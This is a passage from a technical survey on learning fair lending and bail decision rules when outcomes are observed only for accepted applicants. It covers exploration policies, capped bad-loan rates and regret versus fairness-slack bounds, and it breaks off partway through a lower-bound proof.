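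Some learners, such as logistic regression, extrapolate from people in the training data to people outside it, so they may accept someone whom the last rule rejected. If the predicted repayment rates are high enough for a lender to accept some of these applicants, their outcomes can help correct a bad initial rule. If the predictions are too low, the lender rejects those applicants and never finds out that the predictions were wrong.

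Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. They call such a policy exploring, and statisticians call the condition overlap. The lender then weights each label by one over the probability with which it accepted that person. If it accepts 10% of low scorers at random and 8 of the 20 it accepts repay, each of the 20 counts as 10 applicants, so they represent 200 applicants, of whom about 80 would repay. The lender can use these weights to estimate the profit of any other policy. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that exploring policies can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value of v. The proof takes the best policy and gives everyone it rejects a 1/n chance of acceptance. The resulting loss in v shrinks to zero as n grows.

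The result assumes that the lender knows the acceptance probabilities, that no unrecorded information influenced both decisions and outcomes, and that the population stays the same. It also applies to averages over unlimited data. If the lender accepts some applicants with a probability of only 1%, each one accepted stands for 100 applicants, and a single default can change the estimate greatly. Ensign and colleagues treated the problem as a form of apple tasting, in which the features fully determine the outcome, and also concluded that the best decisions involve chance.

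Randomly rejecting an applicant whom the model rates as creditworthy would be hard to justify to them. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore propose a "semi-logistic" policy that accepts everyone whose model score s is at least zero and accepts others with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of −2 gives a 12% chance of acceptance, and a score of −4 gives a 2% chance.

They tested their policies on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, who had been scored by the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. The label was whether the person was rearrested within two years, and the decision was whether to grant parole. With no fairness penalty, the fixed-threshold rule did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies were also ahead on cumulative utility, which counts the utility lost to exploring. They also came consistently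 closer to demographic parity. The experiment used the COMPAS records as ground truth, although the researchers acknowledge that those records probably suffer from selective labels too.

### Testing only people near the threshold

Giving every applicant a chance of getting a loan means sometimes lending to people who are very unlikely to repay. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) limits exploration to applicants whose scores are not too far below the acceptance threshold.

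In their narrower setting, each applicant has a single score. The lender knows the score distributions of good and bad borrowers in each group, except for one number per distribution, such as its centre. It starts with wrong estimates of these numbers and uses them to calculate a threshold θ, with an optional fairness constraint.

To decide how far below θ to go, the lender picks a reference point ω in its estimated distribution of bad borrowers' scores, such as the median. It then sets a lower bound LB so that

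F(ω) − F(LB) = F(θ) − F(ω),

where F(s) is the estimated share of bad borrowers who score below s. If 80% of bad borrowers score below θ and ω is the median, then LB is the score that 20% of them fall below. Moving ω up to the 60th percentile raises LB to the 40th, so the lender tests fewer risky applicants. Each round then has four steps.

1. The lender accepts everyone who scores at least θ, and accepts each person between LB and θ with probability ε.
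2. It keeps all the labels from below θ but only a random fraction ε of those from above, so that neither part of the range is over-represented.
3. If ω is correct, about half of the bad borrowers seen between LB and θ will score below it. If more than half do, the lender lowers its estimate, and if fewer do, it raises it. It updates the estimate for good borrowers in a similar way.
4. It recalculates θ and LB, and over time it reduces ε.

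Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores ends up, on average, with estimates that are too high for both good and bad borrowers, because it sees only people above its threshold. Accepting people at random from anywhere below the threshold corrects the estimates in the long run. So does exploring within the bounded range, provided that the distributions have a single peak, ε stays above zero, and θ stays between the reference points for bad and good borrowers. They first show that low estimates rise on average and high ones fall, so the estimates converge. They then show that the estimates can converge only to the true value.

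The lender never sees anyone below LB, so overlap fails there and the method has to rely on the assumed shape of the distribution. If that shape is wrong, tests within the range may not show what applicants below it are like. The paper extends the method to a normal distribution with two unknown parameters and leaves more general cases open. Reducing several features to one score also loses some performance, about 5% on one data set.

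A fairness constraint can give a disadvantaged group more loans now but slow the correction of its estimates. Suppose equal opportunity lowers the group's threshold from the 80th to the 70th percentile of bad borrowers' scores. With ω at the median, LB rises from the 20th to the 30th percentile, so the tested range shrinks from 60% of bad borrowers to 40%. Yang and colleagues prove that estimates improve more slowly for a group whose threshold the constraint lowers, and faster for a group whose threshold it raises.

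In simulations, the lender that never explored made errors at a growing rate, and unrestricted exploration led to the fewest wrong decisions overall. But when the researchers gave mistakes a weight that grew exponentially with the applicant's distance from the threshold, bounded exploration did better than unrestricted exploration, and the narrower range did best. The better method therefore depends on how much worse it is to lend to someone far below the threshold than to someone just below it.

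They also used the Adult data set, which has census records for 48,842 people and a label for earning more than $50,000 a year. They formed a biased first estimate from 2.5% of the data, then fed in the rest one person at a time, requiring equal opportunity throughout. The estimates improved for both white and non-white people, but the estimate for non-white high earners, of whom the data contained only 1,080, was still wrong at the end. It became accurate only when the researchers added artificial records. Small groups are the most likely to suffer from the feedback loop, and this method is also slow to help them.

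### Capping the number of bad loans

Keswani and colleagues limit the damage differently, by capping the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of accepted people who turn out to have a bad outcome. The FDR is 1 minus precision, so a lender can measure it from its own records. They object to methods that begin by accepting everyone, such as Bechavod and colleagues' method, because a bank is unlikely to tolerate huge losses in its first years.

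Their algorithm sorts applicants into kinds, each a combination of features and group. Kinds whose outcomes the lender has seen often enough form the "exploit" region and all others the "explore" region. In each round, the lender

1. trains a model on the exploit region, with weights that correct for the over-representation of some kinds in past decisions, and holds the model's FDR to a limit b that is stricter than the overall limit α;
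2. applies the model to new applicants in the exploit region and accepts some number n of them;
3. accepts a further n(α − b)/(1 − α) people from the explore region, chosen at random with probabilities that an exploration function g sets;
4. observes the outcomes and moves kinds that it has now seen often enough into the exploit region.

The number in step 3 keeps the overall default rate within the limit even if everyone tested defaults. Suppose α is 15%, b is 10%, and the model accepts 850 people. The lender may test 850 × 0.05/0.85 = 50 more. At worst, 85 of the 850 and all 50 of the people tested default, which is 135 out of 900, or exactly 15%.

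The function g must give every kind of applicant some chance of being tested. It can be uniform or favour people whom the current model rates highly, which saves money but may carry over the model's bias. A third version multiplies the model-based chance by each group's share of the explore region, so a group with few past labels gets more tests.

Keswani and colleagues prove three guarantees that each hold with high probability. Every round meets the FDR limit if the lender's original rule did. On the exploit region, each new model does about as well for every group as any earlier model, by a chosen utility such as accuracy or revenue. After enough rounds, the model is nearly as good for each group as the best rule that meets the FDR limit. None of these guarantees limits the difference between groups, so a group could become better off in every round and still fall further behind the others.

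The guarantees also need an enormous number of applicants. For the FDR limit, the proof uses

n ≥ 12K / (τ ε³ e r) · log(K / (δσ))

applicants per round. K is the number of kinds, τ the cut-off for entering the exploit region, ε the permitted error, e the part of the FDR limit set aside for exploration, r the minimum acceptance rate, δ the chance of failure, and σ the smallest share of exploration that any kind receives. With 1,000 kinds explored equally, τ and r at 0.5, ε at 0.1, and e and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 16 billion applicants per round. The bound on the number of rounds is 1/σ, or 1,000. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and they fall if similar kinds of people have similar outcomes, but they mean that the case for using the method in practice rests on experiments.

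The first experiment used a newer version of the Adult data with about 251,000 Californians, 93% of them white and 7% Black. The researchers treated high income as a stand-in for creditworthiness and split the data into 40 rounds of about 6,300 people. The initial labelled set was mostly people with good outcomes. A good loan earned 200, a bad one lost 500, and the FDR limit was 15%. The second experiment drew 500 people per round from the 1,000 records of the German Credit data and used gender as the group.

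They compared their algorithm with the logistic policy of Kilbertus and colleagues, the bounded exploration of Yang and colleagues, and a method by Miriam Rateike and colleagues that first learns an unbiased representation of the applicants. They also included a model retrained on accepted people under parity and FDR constraints but without exploration, and an ideal model trained on a fully labeled representative sample. Revenue is the average per round, in thousands.

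| Method | Adult: revenue | Adult: FDR | Adult: TPR gap | German: revenue | German: FDR | German: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped exploration, with fairness measures | 74.1 | 15% | 6 points | 8.8 | 11% | 6 points |
| Capped exploration, without them | 71.5 | 15% | 8 points | 6.4 | 11% | 8 points |
| Retraining without exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 11 points | 8.7 | 13% | 6 points |
| Some chance for everyone | 44.9 | 12% | 9 points | 9.7 | 24% | 9 points |
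| Bounded range below the threshold | −14.7 | 35% | 12 points | −1.7 | 29% | 6 points |
| Learned representation | −17.2 | 12% | 2 points | 2.2 | 25% | 5 points |
| Ideal model with all labels | 75.7 | 14% | 12 points | 9.7 | 15% | 15 points |

Capped exploration came close to the ideal model's revenue and stayed within the FDR limit on both data sets. The bounded-range method lost money on both. It has no cap on bad loans, and it assumes distribution shapes that these data may not have. The learned representation had the smallest TPR gaps, but on the Adult data it made so many bad loans in the early rounds that it lost money overall.

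The argument that lenders should explore depends most on the comparison with retraining without exploration, and the evidence from that comparison is weak. On the Adult data, capped exploration with fairness measures earned 3,000 more per round than retraining without exploration, but the standard error of its own revenue was about 12,000. The TPR gap was 11 points (standard error 8) without exploration and 6 points (standard error 4) with it. On the German data, the two methods were practically equal. These results suggest that capped exploration costs the lender little, but they don't establish that it makes decisions fairer. In the experiments, every outcome also arrives before the next round, whereas a loan can take years to repay.

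### Who bears the risk

A person who defaults on a test loan is left with a debt she cannot pay and a damaged credit record. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which their method reduces but cannot remove. In bail decisions, a released defendant may commit a crime and harm someone else. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin toss, and they call for a wider debate on whether courts should use chance at all. An auditor who overrides rejections to obtain labels faces the same objection.

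The experiments measure the lender's losses. The loss of 500 on a bad loan in the tests by Keswani and colleagues is the bank's, and a cap on bad loans protects the bank's revenue. A lender could meet such a cap and still seriously harm the few people who default. Exploration may also affect groups unequally, because choosing more people from a group with few labels speeds up learning about that group but also gives it more of the defaults. Yang and colleagues note that their fairness constraints apply only to ordinary decisions and not to exploration, so their method could give one group more opportunities than another.

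The reply is that refusing to test people harms them too. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, argue that a lender that never explores will keep setting its thresholds too high and accepting too few people from minority groups. If 40 of the 50 people tested in the earlier example repay, ten are worse off, but 40 have loans they would otherwise have been refused, and the lender has reason to accept similar applicants in future. If only ten repay, 40 are worse off and the lender has merely confirmed that it was right to refuse.

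The reply is therefore strongest where the lender has little evidence and could easily be wrong, as with the five borrowers from group B. It is weak for applicants whose poor prospects are well documented, and weaker still where failure would hurt third parties. This favours testing a few people near the threshold over giving everyone a chance, even though the lender may learn more slowly.

Smaller tests can also reduce the harm. In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues consider a bank that offers a small loan in place of a large one, or an employer that offers an internship. The label is less reliable, because someone may repay a small loan and still default on a large one. They model two periods, with exploration only in the first, and prove that full-size loans bring the second period's threshold closer to the best one, assuming normal distributions with equal variance. Small loans nevertheless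 have a lower total cost if

(1 − N₂/N₁)(L₀p₀ − L₁p₁) ≥ l₀(1 − q)p₀.

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two periods, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of bad and good borrowers. The lender loses L₀ when a large loan goes bad, l₀ when a small loan goes bad, and L₁ when it refuses a good borrower. A bad borrower repays a small loan with probability q.

When bad loans are the larger concern, so that L₀p₀ exceeds L₁p₁, this condition can hold only if fewer people apply in the second period than in the first. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that small loans are cheaper for a bank that expects to use the improved rule on many later applicants, although they may be. In simulations on the Adult and FICO data with 500 people in each period and q at 0.5, small loans slowed learning but lowered the lender's total cost. A default on a small loan should usually hurt the borrower less as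 well.

Where any test would be unacceptable, a lender can plan for the worst instead. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that it can give a range for each rejected person's chance of repaying. The lender retrains on the real labels of accepted people and on a pessimistic estimate of the loss for everyone else. For a linear model with the usual logistic loss, the distance between the resulting parameters and those that full labels would have given is, after one round of training, at most a constant times

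E[(1 − O)(u − l)],

where O is 1 for accepted people and u and l are the upper and lower ends of the range. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, this expectation is 0.4. If it can narrow each range to 20 percentage points, the figure falls to 0.08. In a simulated lending market with a fairness penalty, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. The ranges have to come from outside the rejected people's own outcomes, for instance from an assumption about how far repayment chances can differ between similar applicants. If that assumption is too pessimistic about a group the lender has never accepted, the lender will have no labels with which to correct it.

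## Learning a classifier that is fair in every round

A lender that explores can correct its records, but none of the methods described so far guarantees a small gap in error rates while the lender is still learning. Bechavod and colleagues give a learner that is guaranteed to keep the gap in false positive rates (FPR) within a set limit in every round. Its regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of applicants.

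### The limit and the slack

The learner starts with a finite class H of candidate classifiers and sees T applicants, drawn independently from one unknown population. For example, H might contain every rule that requires applicants to meet some subset of 20 yes-or-no criteria, which gives 2^20 rules, or about a million. For each applicant, the learner uses a randomised classifier, or mixture, made up of rules from H.

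A mixture is γ-fair if its FPRs in the two groups differ by at most γ across the whole population. Bechavod and colleagues measure regret against the most accurate γ-fair mixture, but they allow the learner a gap of up to γ + β, where β is the fairness slack. Without this slack, when γ = 0, the learner could safely use only rules that ignore the applicant, such as accepting everyone or tossing a coin, because no finite sample can show that a useful classifier has exactly equal FPRs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must stay within the γ + β limit in all T rounds.

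The same results hold for the true positive rate (TPR), and their techniques also cover demographic parity.

### Comparing rules without the missing labels

A lender never learns which of its refusals were mistakes, so it can't count its errors. The solution is to replace the error count with a penalty that the lender can always calculate.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if accepted | 0 | 1 |
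| Errors if rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Charge if accepted | 0 | 2 |
| Charge if rejected | 1 | 1 |

A rejection costs 1 whatever the hidden label is. For people who would repay, the charge equals the number of errors. For people who would default, it is one more than the number of errors, whether the lender accepts them or not. For any rule and any sequence of applicants, then,

total charge = total errors + number of applicants who would default.

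The last term is the same for every rule, so the rule with the lowest charge also makes the fewest errors.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants would repay. One rule accepts 600 people, of whom 100 default, and rejects 200 good borrowers. It makes 300 errors, and its charge is 2 × 100 + 400 = 600. A second rule accepts 700 people, of whom 140 default, and rejects 140 good borrowers. It makes 280 errors, and its charge is 2 × 140 + 300 = 580. Both the charges and the errors differ by 20. A lender that knew only the charges could tell that the second rule made 20 fewer errors, but not whether the totals were 300 and 280 or, say, 250 and 230.

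With these charges, the learner always sees the loss from the decision it makes, but not the loss from the other one. This is a contextual bandit problem, for which good algorithms already exist. Those algorithms require losses between 0 and 1, so the learner halves the charges. A bandit algorithm with regret R(T) then gives the lender regret of at most 2R(T).

The method also works if the two errors have different costs. If a default costs the lender 5 and refusing a good borrower costs it 2, the charges become 0 for a good loan, 7 for a bad one and 2 for any rejection.

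It does not work for fairness, because the unknown number of people who would default differs between groups and so doesn't cancel when the lender compares the groups' FPRs. To measure the FPR gap, the learner needs labels from people a selective rule would reject.

### Accepting everyone first

The learner gets those labels by accepting the first T₀ applicants, where T₀ is about √T. Accepting everyone gives both groups an FPR of 1, so the learner stays within the limit before it has any information about the population. It also gets a label for every applicant in these rounds, so it can calculate the FPR of any classifier in H, including very strict ones.

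An FPR estimated from n people who defaulted is typically wrong by about 1/√n. If n is of order √T, the error is of order T^(−1/4). The fairness slack β has to cover this error. The learner then keeps every mixture whose FPR gap in the sample is at most γ + β and discards the rest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample gap is within β of the true gap. Then every mixture the learner keeps has a true gap of at most γ + 2β, and the theorem absorbs the factor of 2 into its constant. The learner also keeps the best γ-fair mixture, because its true gap is at most γ, so its sample gap is at most γ + β.

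The learner never revises this set. If the first T₀ applicants are unrepresentative, the learner may exceed the limit in every later round, and the probability of this is at most δ. The labels it collects afterwards improve its accuracy but don't reduce the slack.

### Why two classifiers are enough

Bechavod and colleagues prove that the best fair mixture never has to combine more than two of the million rules in H.

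Each classifier can be drawn as a point, with its error rate on the horizontal axis and its FPR gap (group 1 minus group 0) on the vertical axis. A mixture's error rate and gap are weighted averages of those of its parts, so the mixtures fill the convex polygon around these points. The fairness limit allows only points with a gap between −γ and γ, and the best of these is the leftmost, which has the lowest error rate. It must lie on an edge of the polygon, because from any point inside one could move left without changing the gap. Every edge joins two corners, and every corner is a single classifier, so the best fair mixture is either one classifier or a mixture of two.

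For example, suppose the gap can be at most 4 points in either direction. One classifier has an error rate of 15% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error rate of 20% and a gap of −4 points. The first exceeds the limit, so it can't be used alone. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a gap of 4 points and an error rate of 17.5%, which is lower than the second classifier's 20%.

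The result limits how many mixtures must be measured accurately on the same sample. If classifiers could be combined more freely, some mixture would be more likely to look fair only by chance.

Even so, a million rules form about 550 billion pairs, too many to check individually. Bechavod and colleagues assume that the learner has a subroutine, or oracle, that finds the single classifier in H with the lowest loss when there is no fairness constraint. That problem is hard in theory, although practical methods often do well on it. To add the constraint, they adapt a method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that penalizes the FPR gap. The method calls the subroutine repeatedly, raises the penalty when the gap is too large, and averages the classifiers it gets back. A last step reduces the average to two classifiers.

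Getting within ν of the best cost takes about 1/ν² calls. The regret proof sets ν to 1/T, so a single search could need about T² calls, or a trillion for a million applicants. The method's running time is polynomial in T, which makes it efficient only in the theoretical sense.

### Learning from the remaining applicants

After the first T₀ rounds, the learner has a set of acceptably fair mixtures but not yet a reliable estimate of which is most accurate. It chooses among them with a contextual bandit algorithm, which Bechavod and colleagues adapted from earlier work to allow approximate searches.

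The learner has to estimate the charge of every mixture from decisions that it made using other mixtures. It does so with inverse propensity weights, the same one-over-probability weights that an exploring lender can put on its labels. For a mixture π, the estimated average charge after t rounds is

(1/t) Σ_s charge_s × P[π makes the decision that the learner made in round s] / p_s,

where p_s is the probability with which the learner made that decision. Suppose the learner accepts an applicant with probability 25%, and π would certainly accept her. If she would default, the halved charge for accepting her is 1. When the learner accepts her, it enters 1/0.25 = 4 for π. When it rejects her, it enters 0, because π would have decided differently. The average entry is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is the correct charge.

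Small probabilities again make the estimates noisy, so in each round the learner chooses a probability distribution Q over the fair mixtures that satisfies two conditions:

- **Low regret:** the average of b(π) under Q is at most 4.
- **Low variance:** for every fair mixture π, the average over past applicants of 1/(probability of making π's decision) is at most 4 + b(π).

Here b(π) is the estimated regret of π per round, divided by 4(e − 2)μ ln T. The number μ is the minimum probability the learner gives each decision, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

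The first condition makes the learner use mainly mixtures that have done well so far, and the second makes it keep testing the others. If b(π) is 0, because no mixture has done better than π, the learner must make π's decisions often enough to keep the average weight at or below 4, which means a probability of roughly 25%. If b(π) is 16, the average weight may be as high as 20, so a probability of about 5% is enough. The learner therefore spends most of its testing on mixtures that might still be the best.

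To find Q, the learner starts with a weight of zero on every mixture. Whenever the weights break the first condition, it shrinks them all. Otherwise, it raises the weight of the mixture that most violates the second condition. Once no violation is left, it puts any remaining weight on the mixture with the lowest estimated charge. Bechavod and colleagues show that this process always ends, which also proves that the two conditions are compatible.

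An average of mixtures stays within the fairness limit if each mixture does, because its FPR gap is the average of their gaps. The minimum probability μ doesn't widen the gap either, because it amounts to sometimes accepting or rejecting people regardless of their features, which has a gap of zero.

But it means that some strong applicants are refused by chance. With a million rules, a million applicants and δ at 0.001, the μ used in the proof is still about 24% in the last round, so even the safest borrower would have at least that chance of rejection. A smaller μ might work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

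### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 makes two assumptions beyond a fixed population. First, people with bad outcomes in each group must make up at least some constant share of all applicants. Second, H must contain four simple rules: accept everyone, reject everyone, accept only the first group, and accept only the second. For any γ ≥ 0 and any δ up to 1/√T, the learner then satisfies

FPR gap ≤ γ + β in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ,

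β = O(√(ln(|H|/δ)) / T^(1/4)),

expected regret = Õ(√T · ln(|H|/δ)).

The O hides a constant, and the Õ hides further logarithmic factors as well.

The regret has three parts. The first T₀ rounds add at most one error each. The bandit phase adds at most twice the bandit algorithm's regret, because the charges are halved. Finally, the learner may discard the best fair mixture because of a misleading sample. This happens with probability at most δ and causes at most T errors, so it adds at most δT ≤ √T.

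Requiring fairness here adds little to how fast regret grows with T, because regret of order √T is unavoidable in apple tasting even without a fairness constraint. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a simple reason why √T is also achievable. If a learner starts a test in a share κ of rounds, the tests add about κT to its regret, and the chances it misses by testing too rarely add about 1/κ. The sum is smallest when κ is about 1/√T. The paper proves that regret of order √T is possible even with a penalty for each switch between decisions.

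The slack, β, is a more serious concern. With a million applicants, a million rules and δ = 0.001, its formula gives 14 percentage points, leaving out the unknown constant. This guarantee would be of little use to a regulator that wanted a gap of at most 5 points.

A constraint on the FPR needs some slack because the FPR depends on labels that the learner hasn't seen. No slack is needed when the learner can check the constraint in advance. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) require that two people's acceptance probabilities differ by at most L times the distance between their features, so that similar people have similar chances. The learner can verify this without any outcomes, and their algorithms satisfy it exactly in every round. Their regret is of order √T with up to three features, and of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with d features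 when d is four or more. With ten features and a million applicants, this is about 215,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, before constants and logarithms. They prove that no algorithm can have a better rate when distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. Regret can therefore be high even without slack, since this constraint is much more demanding than one on group averages.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study learners that must obey a constraint in every round while still learning what it is. Their regret bound includes a measure of how hard it is to learn safely, and they prove that some such term is necessary. For linear constraints, they get regret of order √T. Their method estimates the constraint as it runs, whereas a lender learns about its FPR gap only from people it accepts.

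### Exploring first and then stopping

A much simpler method accepts everyone for about T^(2/3) rounds, picks the fair mixture that made the fewest errors on that sample, and uses it for all remaining applicants. Accepting everyone causes up to T^(2/3) errors. Estimates from that many labels are wrong by about T^(−1/3), which adds another T^(2/3) errors over T rounds. The fairness slack is also T^(−1/3).

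Bechavod and colleagues call this regret suboptimal, but the slack is smaller than in Theorem 3.1. Their own algorithm can also reduce the slack by exploring for longer. For any α from 1/4 to 1/2, it can have regret of order T^(2α) and slack of order T^(−α), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. The simple method matches it at α = 1/3. For a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, the trade-off is as follows.

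| α | Regret | Fairness slack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (Theorem 3.1) | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1/3 (same as the simple method) | 10,000 | 1 point |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 points |

The simple method also does as well as the bandit algorithm when α is at least 1/3. It accepts everyone for T^(2α) rounds and then makes about T^(1−α) further errors, which for these values of α is no more than it made while accepting everyone. The bandit phase improves the rate only for a lender that can tolerate a slack larger than T^(−1/3).

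A lender with a strict limit has to set γ below that limit to leave room for the slack. If the limit is 5 points and the slack is 1 point, it should set γ to 4 points. Bechavod and colleagues prove that tightening the limit by some number of points raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most the same number. This is because a lender can take the best mixture with a gap of 5 points and, for just under 1% of applicants, replace it with the rule that accepts everyone in the group with the lower FPR and no one else. That brings the gap down to 4 points and raises the error rate by less than 1 point.

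The tighter limit can increase the number of errors over T rounds by up to T times the slack. For a million applicants, that maximum is about 32,000 errors with the slack in Theorem 3.1, but 10,000 with the slack of the simple method. By these bounds, the simple method is therefore better under a strict limit, even though its ordinary regret is higher.

The repair relies on a rule that decides by group alone, which a bank would have trouble defending if the groups were defined by race or sex. The bank could also reduce the gap from 5 points to 4 by rejecting applicants at random, but it would have to reject 20% of them this way.

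### When the population changes

The learner measures fairness only at the start, so its chosen mixtures can become unfair undetected if the population later changes. Measuring again might not be enough. Bechavod and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Avrim Blum and colleagues showing that when applicants arrive in an arbitrary order, it can be impossible to equalise FPRs and TPRs even on average over time. This holds even if the learner sees every label and each classifier it may choose is fair by itself.

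Demographic parity is easier. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) allows an arbitrary sequence of applicants and outcomes. Before each round, the learner finds out the population in which it must equalise acceptance rates, and it equalises them exactly. With M groups, N kinds of applicant, K possible decisions and T applicants, its regret can be of order √(MNKT ln K). For two groups, 100 kinds, two decisions and a million applicants, this is about 17,000, ignoring constant factors. If the learner doesn't know the population, it can use the people who have applied so far.

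Their learner is compared only with rules that have parity in all of these populations. The more the population changes, the fewer such rules there are, so low regret against them is a weaker guarantee. Their method also doesn't extend directly to the FPR, because the learner can't know before each round which applicants would default.

Lending decisions can themselves change the population. In their work on performative prediction, Valdrighi and colleagues look for a stable model, meaning one that is the best fit for the population that results from using it. With full labels, retraining leads to a stable model as long as the population doesn't react too strongly. Their pessimistic retraining method, which assumes a range for each rejected person's chance of repaying, stays within a distance of

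κ / (1 − η)

of that model in the long run. Here κ is the largest error from a single round of retraining, and η, which must be below 1, increases with the strength of the population's reaction. If η is 0.5, the missing labels can eventually move the model at most twice as far as they could in one round.

In simulations with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the ranges for rejected people narrowed to about 8 percentage points on average. The narrowing relies on a limit on how much similar applicants differ. A lender with a fixed threshold can't work out this limit from accepted people alone, so in one experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants. Their guarantees assume unlimited data in each round. The method penalizes violations of demographic parity but doesn't limit the FPR gap.

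Valdrighi and colleagues' paper on long-term fairness does deal with measures that need labels. It lets past decisions change people's features but assumes that people with the same features always have the same chance of repaying. The learner fills in the missing labels with predictions and then measures the gap. For accuracy parity, the true gap is at most ω if the measured gap and the bias from the predictions are each at most ω/2. The conditions for equal TPR are stricter. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm's results came close to those of one that had every label. The algorithm limits the gap at each step but has no regret bound like that of Theorem 3.1.

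### When applicants adapt to the rule

Applicants may also change what the lender sees, for example by paying off a credit card just before applying. In *Strategic Apple Tasting*, Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023) let each applicant alter their features by a distance of up to δ, which here is a limit on manipulation, not a probability. The lender announces its rule first, and anyone who can qualify by altering their features does so. The lender sees only the altered features.

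Their main algorithm shifts a linear threshold to allow for these changes, and it learns only from accepted people whose features are certain to be genuine. Its regret is of order √T, but with a constant of about (1 − δ)^(−d) for d features. With ten features and δ at 0.5, the constant is 1,024, so the bound for a million applicants exceeds one million and guarantees nothing.

They also analyse a method that accepts everyone at first, when nobody has a reason to alter their features, and then fixes a rule. Its regret is of order d · T^(2/3), or about 100,000 in the same example. If applicants can arrive in an arbitrary order, the regret rises to order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or about 316,000, and the computation per round grows exponentially.

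Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, add noisy labels, so two people with the same features can have different outcomes. They still obtain regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The methods in both papers are designed for good decisions overall rather than equal error rates. The method of Bechavod and colleagues would collect unaltered features in its first phase, because it accepts everyone. Once it became selective, people would start altering their features. If this were easier for one group, more of that group's bad borrowers would be accepted, and the FPR gap would no longer match the one in the initial sample.

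### When a group is small

The assumption that each group has a constant share of bad outcomes hides how much data small groups require. Suppose a group makes up 1% of applicants and 10% of its members would default. Then one applicant in 1,000 is a group member who would default. If the learner begins by accepting 1,000 people, they will include one such person on average, and there is a 37% chance they include none. Estimating the group's FPR to within about 3 percentage points would take around 1,000 such people, which means accepting about a million applicants.

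Some work aims for low regret within each group instead. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) does this for apple tasting with overlapping groups. One of its methods divides people into non-overlapping parts, such as young women and older women, and runs a separate learner on each. In a part with n members, the learner tests one randomly chosen person out of every n^(1/3), which is one in 10 for a part with 1,000 members and one in 100 for a part with a million. Members of the smaller part are therefore ten times as likely to be tested, and so to face the risks of a test loan.

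*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(T(d + log(1/ζ))) that holds for many groups at once with probability 1 − ζ, where d measures how complex the groups and rules are. The theorem covers independent applicants and doesn't restrict labels to people who were accepted. A learner could satisfy a bound of this size while making an error on every member of a group with fewer than √T members. Low regret in each group also wouldn't make FPRs equal, because the most accurate rule for one group may have a much higher FPR than the most accurate rule for another.

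### How many applicants the proof needs

Bechavod and colleagues report no experiments, so the only evidence about how their method would perform is the proof itself. The proof bounds the error in each mixture's estimated regret per round by

1000 · ln(|H|²T²/δ) / √t.

Regret per round can't exceed 1, so this bound is informative only once it falls below 1. With a million rules and δ at 1/√T, that takes about 7 billion applicants. The paper doesn't optimize the constant in the bound, so the algorithm might learn far sooner. Testing this would require an experiment with a faster replacement for the trillion-call search and a way to handle loans whose outcomes arrive years after the decision. The simple method needs neither the search in every round nor the random rejections, so it is the more natural one to test first.

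## Why regret and fairness slack cannot both be small

Bechavod and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that every learner faces a trade-off between regret and fairness slack. Suppose a learner runs for T rounds and must keep the gap in false positive rates (FPR) within β = T^(−α) in every round, for some α between 0 and 1/2. Its regret is measured against the best rule with a gap of exactly zero, so β is the slack. In the worst case, its expected regret is at least of order T^(2α), which equals 1/β², so halving the slack quadruples this lower bound.

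The proof uses two populations that are hard to tell apart. A rule that is fair in one is unfair in the other.

### Two nearly identical populations

Bechavod and colleagues divide each population into two groups of equal size, here called A and B, each with four equally common types of applicant. The table shows each type's chance of repaying.

| Type | Group A, both populations | Group B, population 1 | Group B, population 2 |
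|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 4β | 0.5 − 4β | 0.5 + 4β |
| 2 | 0.5 − 4β | 0.5 + 4β | 0.5 − 4β |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The populations differ only in whether type 1 or type 2 is safer in group B. If β is 1 percentage point, the safer type repays 54% of the time and the other 46%.

The learner can use four classifiers or any mixture of them. One accepts everyone, one rejects everyone, and the other two are h₁ and h₂. h₁ accepts types 1 and 3 from both groups, while h₂ accepts types 1 and 3 from group A and types 2 and 3 from group B.

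| Classifier | Error, population 1 | FPR gap, population 1 | Error, population 2 | FPR gap, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reject everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h₁ | 0.25 | 4β | 0.25 − 2β | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.25 − 2β | 0 | 0.25 | 4β |

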